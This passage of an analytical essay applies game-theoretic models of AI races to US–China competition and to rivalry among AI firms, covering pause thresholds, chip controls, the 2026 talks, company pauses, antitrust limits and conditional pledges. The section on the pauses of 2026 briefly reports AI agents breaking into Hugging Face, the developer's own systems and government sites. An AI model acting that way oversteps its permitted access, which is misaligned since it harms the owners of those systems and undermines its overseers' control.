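- (*s*W/(1 − *s*)) × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1 when the rival races

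With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these formulas become 5.18*q* − 1 and 19.73*q* − 1. Applying both to each state gives four thresholds. Because *q* is small for the leader and large for the laggard, a cost high enough to make the leader pause may be too low to stop the laggard from racing.

| Gap | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Leader pauses if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Laggard pauses if leader races | Outcome when C = 2 |
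|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 | Both pause, or both race |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.42 | Both race |
| 0.3 | −0.75 | −0.06 | 3.93 | 17.79 | Leader pauses, laggard races |

Suppose both states think losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. At parity, each pauses if the other does, as in an assurance game. Racing against a paused rival would raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but the risk of losing control outweighs that gain.

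At a gap of 0.1, the laggard has only a 27% chance of winning if both pause. Racing while the leader pauses raises this to 62%, which is enough to justify the risk, so the laggard races whatever the leader does. The leader would pause if the laggard did, but it will not pause alone, so both race. At a gap of 0.3, the leader can pause and still win 82% of the time, so it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races because it has almost nothing to lose.

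With C at 2, the laggard stops cooperating at a gap of about 0.03, and the leader starts pausing alone at about 0.17. The gaps in between are the most dangerous because both states race, which carries a 15% risk of disaster. At a gap of 0.3, where the leader pauses, disaster requires the laggard to win and then lose control, which has only a 2.7% chance of happening. The formulas in Roussel and colleagues' paper put the peak temptation to race at a small gap, although the paper says it comes when the states are level. A mutual race stops being the only equilibrium when C reaches 1.59 at parity, compared with about 3.1 at a gap of 0.13.

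The laggard would be more willing to pause if the prize W were smaller, the uncertainty σ greater, or its estimate of C higher. At a gap of 0.1, it would pause alongside the leader if W fell below 0.79. Doubling σ to 0.2 at the same gap makes the leader willing to pause alone, and the laggard then pauses too. If C is above about 4.2, no laggard would race against a paused leader, however far behind it was, so in this model a laggard refuses a mutual pause only if it thinks losing control would be bad but bearable. A government that counted human extinction as its own loss would presumably put C well above 4.2.

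The model cannot represent a government that thinks racing is both fast and safe, because it uses the same value, 0.15, for the speed gained by racing and the risk racing creates. If racing gave the same boost with only a 1% risk, then at a gap of 0.3 and a C of 2, a leader facing a racing laggard would get 0.92 by racing and 0.81 by pausing, so it would race. A large lead makes a leader willing to pause alone only if the leader also takes the danger seriously.

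### Why this model never produces chicken

The game can be chicken only if C is below a state's first threshold, so that the state races against a paused rival, and above its second, so that it pauses against a racing one. But one plus the second threshold is *s*e^*B* times one plus the first, or 3.81 times when σ is 0.1. The second threshold is therefore always higher, and no value of C meets both conditions.

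No value of σ produces chicken when C is zero or more. The second threshold falls below the first only when σ is above about 0.92, and the first threshold is then negative for both states at any gap.

At a gap of 0.3, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The leader would pause whatever the laggard did, so it has no reason to hold out for a concession, as it would in a game of chicken. As in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader makes the first concession.

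The situation could become a game of Chicken again if a second racer added more danger. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge one way this might happen, since a state that lost the race might go on to build its own system.

### What each side knows about the gap

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let each state choose any level of safety instead of only racing or pausing. A state's performance is its capability minus its investment in safety. The better performer is more likely to win, and the winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. "Decisiveness" is how strongly a small lead in performance affects the result, and "enmity" is how much a state loses if its rival wins.

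If each state knows the other's capability and the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, capped at 1 (full safety). With enmity at 0.9, the leader chooses 11% of full safety at a gap of 0.1, 33% at a gap of 0.3 and 100% at a gap of 0.9. The laggard chooses a tenth of the leader's level. Both states therefore choose less safety as the gap narrows, and none at parity.

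This seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues, whose evenly matched states can agree to pause. The results differ because of how bad a disaster is in each model. Emery-Xu and colleagues give disaster a payoff of 0, and a state with maximum enmity also gets 0 if its rival wins, so it will run any risk to avoid losing. Roussel and colleagues' model behaves similarly when C is 0 and W is 1, with both states racing until the gap reaches about 0.29, after which the leader pauses. A close race therefore leads to recklessness or makes an agreement possible, depending on whether the two governments think a disaster would be much worse than losing.

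Learning each other's capabilities can raise or lower the risk, because states that find they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that find they are close cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. Roussel and colleagues had conjectured that uncertainty about relative capability would make a pause easier, but on this evidence that holds only for highly decisive races.

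Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the four combinations with historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missile race: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race shows how a bluff can backfire. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly demonstrated a small Soviet lead, and President Eisenhower responded by speeding up the American satellite programme.

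Four chosen cases cannot confirm the model, and they have other possible explanations. Most states that stayed out of the nuclear race, for example, got civilian technology in return and feared retaliation if they joined it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that enmity matters. In their dynamic model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize that work as showing that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A large American lead might therefore lower the risk if China saw the United States as a competitor, but raise it if China saw the United States as an enemy.

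### Why a single number misleads

Both models describe a state's strength with one number, which Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest depends on factors such as GDP and military spending. But compute, talent and algorithms differ in how easily a state can keep them from rivals. A government can count chips and block their export, while ideas spread through papers, departing staff and the study of a rival's products. Two states that are equally far behind can therefore have very different prospects, depending on which of these they lack.

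Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates two sources of a laggard's progress. One is its own research, which grows with its compute. The other is diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. Diffusion slows as the laggard gets closer, because there is less left to copy. If the leader stops and the laggard's own research advances at a constant rate, the laggard catches up after

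*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ

months, where δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. A laggard that is six months behind but needs twelve to catch up must have been getting about 80% of its progress from diffusion.

Gan's full model also lets compute grow and lets AI speed up research. The table below shows how many months a laggard needs to reach the leader's level after it secretly resumes development during a mutual pause. In every row, the laggard starts six months behind.

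| Progress from diffusion | Own research speed relative to leader's | Resumes at once | Resumes after 12 months | Resumes after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The same six-month lag can thus give the leader a year to respond or less than five months. That time also shrinks during the pause because both sides keep adding chips. Neither side's AI improves, so an observer who tracked only the capability gap would miss the change.

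The first row matters most for whether a leader can risk going first. In that case, a leader can stop alone for up to 12 months without being overtaken. If it slows down instead, it can stay ahead by advancing at least as fast as the laggard does through its own research. That pace takes less than 1% of the leader's compute, compared with half at full speed. The gap still narrows, so the leader would have less time to respond if the laggard later sprinted.

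Gan calculates that if the leader pauses alone for 12 months while continuing safety research, the risk of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% if both countries pause. On these figures, the leader gets nearly all the benefit of a mutual pause without the laggard's consent. This result depends on the assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's project. Gan takes the lag, the catch-up time and the risk of racing from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and does not present them as measurements.

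### What a freeze, a cap and a licence ask of each side

Rules that sound equal can demand very different things. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the laggard has 40.

| Limit | What the leader must do | What the laggard must do |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current levels | Stay at 100 | Stay at 40 |
| Equal cap of 50 | Give up 50 | Nothing until it has added 10 |
| Licence for any project using more than 60 | Seek approval for its largest projects | Nothing until it has added more than 20 |

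Under a freeze, the leader gives up future growth but keeps its advantage of two and a half to one. The laggard has to accept second place for as long as the freeze lasts. In Gan's model, each side's share of control under an agreement is the same as it would be in a contested race, so the laggard has less to gain when the leader is stronger. With equal shares, cooperation is possible for 18.9 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. This period falls to 10.8 months if the leader's share is 55%, and to 2.9 months if it is 60%.

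Under a freeze on AI capability alone, the leader would keep its better model, but growing stocks of chips would make that advantage easier to erase, as the table of catch-up times shows. A leader that wants to preserve its position would therefore want the freeze to cover chips too, but a laggard has most reason to resist that version.

An equal cap reverses the problem. If it covered enough of what makes the leader stronger, it could close the gap in Roussel and colleagues' model from 0.3 to 0. With C at 2, both sides could then pause and receive 0.5 each, compared with 0.76 for the leader and 0.10 for the laggard without the cap. The laggard gains more than the leader loses, so both could in principle benefit if the laggard compensated the leader, but without compensation the leader has no reason to accept the cap. A weaker cap could be worse than none, because narrowing the gap only from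 0.3 to 0.1 would lead both sides to race, whereas the leader pauses without a cap.

A licensing threshold may bind only the leader at first, even if the agreement treats both countries alike. The laggard can sign without immediately giving anything up and continue to catch up until it reaches the threshold. The leader's concession is then nearly unilateral, although the laggard has promised to accept the same rule later. If better algorithms let the laggard do more with less compute, it might match the leader without ever needing a licence. Lowering the threshold as algorithms improved would address this, but each reduction would reopen the question of whom it binds.

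### The gap between the United States and China

The American lead over China looks much larger in chips than in models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset in March 2025 and China about 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, and both countries have built a great deal since. ChinaTalk more recently estimated that Chinese developers were six or seven months behind American ones in capability.

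Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. A country with a fifth of the leader's compute would then do its own research about 45% as fast. That is close to the second row of the catch-up table, where the laggard catches up with a paused leader in less than eight months. The calculation is rough, because countries also use their chips to serve customers and China can rent computing power abroad.

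People in Washington describe the lead differently. President Trump said in November 2026 that the United States was leading "by a lot" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). In Roussel and colleagues' terms, Trump's description suggests a gap nearer 0.3 and McGuire's one nearer 0.1. With C at 2, the United States would pause alone at the larger gap, while both countries would race at the smaller one.

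### What chip controls do to a possible agreement

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could rent computing power from overseas data centres that used chips the companies were not allowed to import. A US rule now requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

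The rule may greatly affect some companies. Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chips sold directly to China seem to matter less. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence but that Chinese companies had ordered few, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributed the low orders to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

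In Gan's model, measures that resemble chip controls give the leader little extra time. Cutting the laggard's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Halving the rate of diffusion, which would mean protecting algorithms better, lengthens it to 14.9. These results assume that the laggard gets most of its progress from diffusion. Controls would matter more against a laggard that relied on its own research. They could also create such a laggard by leading China to build an independent chip industry it would not otherwise have built.

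Controls make the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. As the gap widens from 0.1 to 0.3 in Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader becomes willing to pause alone, but the value of C at which the laggard would join a paused leader rises from 2.79 to 3.93. Amodei's plan to keep the controls while slowing down makes sense if they are meant to let the United States slow down first safely. But they may make China less likely to sign a mutual limit, unless the United States offers to relax them in exchange. *The IAEA Solution* models a similar trade, in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

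### The talks of 2026

The American lead seems to have made the US government more willing to talk. Bessent said in May 2026 that talks with China on AI were possible because the United States was ahead. In September the two countries held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The incident channel followed at the presidents' summit later that month.

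The channel would be useful whichever country was ahead. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, said that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be likely to trigger a warning. Bessent suggested that future talks could also cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Neither country has to give up any of its position to discuss these threats. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that by mid-November the governments had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

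The Shenzhen talks took place on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the presidents' understanding on human control of military AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition.

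The American position on limits that would affect the competition is hard to reconcile with Roussel and colleagues' model. In the model, a state that is far ahead should be the first to pause, and at a gap of 0.3 it would not race at any C of zero or more. Yet Bessent said after the summit, "We must stay ahead". Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

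One possible explanation is that the administration thinks the risk from racing is far below 15%, in which case even a secure leader would continue. Another is that it privately believes the lead is smaller than Trump says. Bessent gave a third reason, which is not in the model, when he described Chinese AI models as a source of cyberattacks and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If he is right, the United States needs its lead to protect itself as well as to win the race, and a pause would harm it more than it does in the model.

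China's position fits that of a laggard that fears being locked in, though its public objections are to American restrictions and its government has not had to respond to a binding limit on both countries. On 1 December a commerce ministry spokesperson said that the rules on overseas computing power and advanced chips were an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to 蕭's Hong Kong news report *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. The foreign ministry supports the dialogue on the basis of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", in Yeni Safak's paraphrase, and wants the United Nations to have a central role. China might accept an equal cap and reject a freeze, or it might reject both. Only an offer that left it room to catch up would help show which.

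The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had said he expected it to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government appears to have published results by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

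## Why firms wait for rivals and governments

A company that pauses AI development can lose its customers, investors and researchers to a rival, while a country that pauses keeps its territory and its taxpayers. Unlike states, companies are also subject to competition law, which restricts what they may agree with one another, and to a government that can impose the same limit on all of them at once.

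### Customers, investors and staff

These groups sometimes push for responsible practices instead of speed. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says other companies become much more interested in a practice once a few people have done this, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice just to appear a good fit, which would mislead the companies they rejected.

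Staff also leave companies they consider reckless. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives", according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Days later Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027, citing safety. He said a private company could make decisions that did not necessarily serve its business or shareholders, according to the Israeli news site ynet.

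Anthropic went ahead with its listing. It warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, the company announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the stock that day. But investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster, so a company that blames its shareholders for its haste would have to justify that claim.

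### More firms, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

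They also find a critical market size below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

A simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose *n* equal firms compete for a prize worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a disaster costs every firm 100. A firm's chance of winning is its share of everything the firms spend on speed. If it wins after putting a fraction *a* of its resources into speed, its AI causes a disaster with probability 0.2√*a*. In equilibrium, the risk of disaster is

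*d* = 10*k* / (10*k* + 55), where *k* = (*n* − 1)/*n*

| Number of firms | Share of resources put into speed | Risk of disaster | Expected value of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 8.3% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 29% | 10.8% | −1.9 |
| 5 | 40% | 12.7% | −4.0 |
| 10 | 49% | 14.1% | −5.5 |

With three firms, winning is worth −1.9 on average, but losing is worth −10.8, because the loser bears the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. Each firm's overall payoff is −7.8. If one firm dropped out and the other two slowed to the pace of a two-firm race, the firm that left would get −8.3. Each firm therefore stays in the race, even though it would prefer the race to be called off.

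This helps explain how the head of an AI company can sincerely warn of catastrophe and still invest billions in AI. It also gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out that common rules relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

Going first looks better in this model than in most of those in the earlier sections. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to more safety, its competitors should respond by slowing down too. In the two-firm example, suppose one firm cuts its spending on speed from 17% of its resources to 10%. If its rival doesn't react, the cautious firm's payoff falls from −3.8 to −4.2. But the rival's best reply is to cut its own share to about 12%, since it now needs less speed to keep its chance of winning. The risk of disaster then falls to 6.7%, and payoffs rise to −2.5 for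 the cautious firm and −1.6 for its rival, so both firms gain but the rival gains more.

The commitment has to be believable, because once the rival has slowed down, the first firm would do slightly better by raising its own share to 14%. The rival also has to be able to see how the firm divides its resources, which AI companies rarely publish.

Reducing the number of firms lowers the risk in this model, but a merger of AI companies would also concentrate power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend part of the extra money on safety. In a market above the critical size, it makes AGI more dangerous. A government that restricts computing power without considering how many firms are competing could therefore increase the risk.

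### What competition law allows

Companies could avoid the disadvantage of going first by agreeing to stop together, but in the United States such an agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, such as agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors not to develop or release products.

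Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it. Other developers are told and pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. The legal risk depends on how firmly they are committed:

- If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who can order a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output.
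- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court could condemn it without considering its purpose.

Commitment, notification, inspection and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Safety may not be an adequate defence. An association of engineers once argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more receptive to a defence based on catastrophic risks from AI. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

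Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

 

ynet reports that Altman took a different view days later: the companies need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, though they would need Washington's help to coordinate internationally. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, was harsher. He wrote that companies that really wanted to slow down should do so without asking permission, and that demanding a legal framework first could look like extortion.

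Sacks is right that the law allows each company to stop on its own. Competition law matters to a company that would stop only if its rivals did, because it needs an agreement to be sure they will. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into collaboration among competitors in February 2026, and Felstead would like new guidance to cover safety pauses. A statute requiring every developer to stop at a specified level of capability would be an even cleaner solution, because complying with it would not be a conspiracy.

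### The pauses and promises of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that called for the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, but neither gave anything up by doing so, because the statement didn't call for an actual slowdown.

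OpenAI slowed its model development in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and the company's own research systems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

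The pause was narrower than it sounds. OpenAI had also restricted work on Astra, an unreleased model that it thought might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. In the following week, the computing power allotted to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, according to 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026). But the allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the cut. These figures imply that the total allotment fell by only about 2%. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

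No rival followed OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had argued a few days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. This is weak evidence about how companies respond to a concession, because OpenAI was repairing its own systems, which it had reason to do whatever its rivals did, and it had not asked them for anything in return.

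By 12 September Anthropic had changed its mind. In an essay that day, Amodei argued that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He gave that incident and the recent acceleration of AI research as his reasons for slowing down, so OpenAI's pause may not have influenced him. Within hours, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic on outside evaluators (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026), the clearest case of reciprocation in 2026. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" (Sharma, *From AI race to AI brakes*, 2026) and linked it to his own proposal for a testing body, but he did not promise to match the step.

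Eight days later, OpenAI paused training again, from 20 September to 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the company's second pause in three months. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on the third day of the pause. Both companies had by then endorsed a slower pace, but neither had said it would stop when the other did.

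Anthropic has made bigger sacrifices than admitting evaluators. Amodei said in October that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The delay announced on 30 November pushed the start of its next model's training from November to January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants regulators to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading company.

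OpenAI replied the same day by proposing two safety principles for the whole industry, according to the technology publication InfoQ. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would otherwise have begun, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic's 26 October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the November announcement was only partly new.

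Companies have quickly copied measures that don't slow them down, such as admitting evaluators, but no leading company has publicly presented a pause as a response to a rival's. This pattern fits a prisoner's dilemma, but it also fits an assurance game in which each company doubts that the others' pauses would last. Two-week pauses that are announced after they have begun or ended give a rival little time to respond and little reason to think responding would achieve anything.

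### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Leading AI companies publish policies on the safeguards they will adopt as their models become more dangerous. Some of these policies make exceptions for competition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

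Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said more generally that some protections are worth much less to society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that Google's own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic's 2024 policy contained an exception much like OpenAI's. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. It also dropped its earlier promise to hold back whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that stopping alone would not help if competitors carried on.

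These exceptions are defensible, because one more developer's restraint may prevent little harm if a dangerous system is already available. But the exceptions also let the least careful company lower everyone's standards, and each company judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

In June 2026 Anthropic made a conditional promise. It said "we expect that we would" slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. Felstead quotes this as a market leader's offer to halt its most lucrative work. Tech Trenches dismissed it as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. Both readings are possible, because a company in an assurance game would make this offer, but so would one that was confident nobody would accept it.

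By the autumn, both companies were describing their restraint in less conditional terms. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief wrote that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and he did not mention competitors. Anthropic's November delay does not depend on competitors either. But each company still decides when its own safeguards are sufficient, so a rival has gained little it can rely on.

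### A national law and the rivals it cannot reach

A national law could replace these judgements with a common rule. In the two-firm example, if a law capped spending on speed at 10% of each firm's resources, both would get −1.6. Without a law, both would get −3.8, while a firm that made the cut first would get −2.5 if its rival partly followed. Under the law, the firms would not have to trust each other, and making the cut together would not break competition law.

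OpenAI and Anthropic both now ask for such rules. Lehane called for mandatory federal requirements that would apply only to the few companies building the most capable models, and endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. Amodei wants rules that would block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the leading sponsors of three state AI laws called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately rather than wait for Congress. Felstead doubts that this kind of agreement would be legal.

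Liability is another way to restrain every firm without an agreement among them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that competition can force firms to race even when they expect to be worse off for it, and argues that well-designed private liability would deter unsafe releases. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but smaller disasters would arise from the same failures of control, so a firm that feared paying for those would also take more care to avoid extinction.

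A law binds only the firms in its government's jurisdiction. If one of the two firms in the example is American and the other Chinese, an American cap amounts to a concession by the American firm alone. It is worth −2.5 if the Chinese firm responds by slowing down and −4.2 if it does not. The stalemate between the firms then becomes a stalemate between their governments.

American companies have often cited this to argue that the government should support them and regulate them lightly. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the idea of an arms race with China a critical asset for US AI firms because it brings them government patronage. Earlier in 2026, Amodei himself argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. Lehane asked for regulation but warned that it should not drive innovation overseas.

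The argument from foreign competition can serve a company's interests and still be correct. Its strength depends on how much of the company's lead a law would use up. According to WPXI, Amodei says that the leading American developers are usually at most a few months apart and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. On his figures, the nearest rivals are American, and a national law would bind them too. Foreign competition is therefore a better argument against a long or repeated delay than against a short one that applies to every American company.

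The US government is not eager to pass such a law. In September, Trump dismissed the companies' warnings, saying that "very negative forces" were raising scenarios that would not happen. One of the government's advisers was telling the companies to go first, while they were asking for a law that would bind them all.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a joint declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The heads of ten companies also signed it: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

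The governments of the United States and China did not sign the international AI safety declaration, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. xAI is also not on the list of signatories. The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but did not sign, though the declaration remains open to them.

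The developers promised to publish what they know about their models' capabilities and risks, to help qualified independent experts test the models, and to have a way to shut the models down. Signatories also agreed to create a common framework for evaluating models, paying particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

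None of these commitments limits how large a model a company may train or how quickly it may train the next one. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. A company that signed has therefore not made a first concession in the strict sense, although shared tests and incident reports could make a later limit easier to check.

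OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States, which has the most power over them, did not. France and Canada can regulate what these companies sell in their markets, and they have more direct authority over Mistral and Cohere, which are based there, but they cannot stop a training run in the United States. Google, Meta and every developer in China remain free to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic without having made even these promises.

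## Conditional agreements and inspection

A government or company that fears pausing alone can promise to pause if and only if its rival does. This removes the risk of signing first. The rival could still sign and then secretly carry on, so the two sides also need inspections.

### Signing without going first

In the prisoner's dilemma of the worked example, both players race and each gets −2.625. Suppose each can sign a pledge to pause that binds it only if the other signs too. If both sign, both pause and get 0. If only one signs, the pledge has no effect and both race, as they would have done anyway. Signing can therefore help a player but cannot hurt it. A player that instead promised to pause unconditionally would get −9.75, because its rival's best reply would be to race.

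The pledge is just as safe in an assurance game, where it also means neither player has to guess whether the other will pause. In a deadlock, neither player would sign, because a mutual race is worth 1.475 and a mutual pause is worth 0. In chicken, the decision depends on the payoff a player expects without the pledge. A player gains by signing if it expects −5.75, the average when neither side can predict the other, but it will refuse if it is confident that its rival will back down, because it then expects 4.5.

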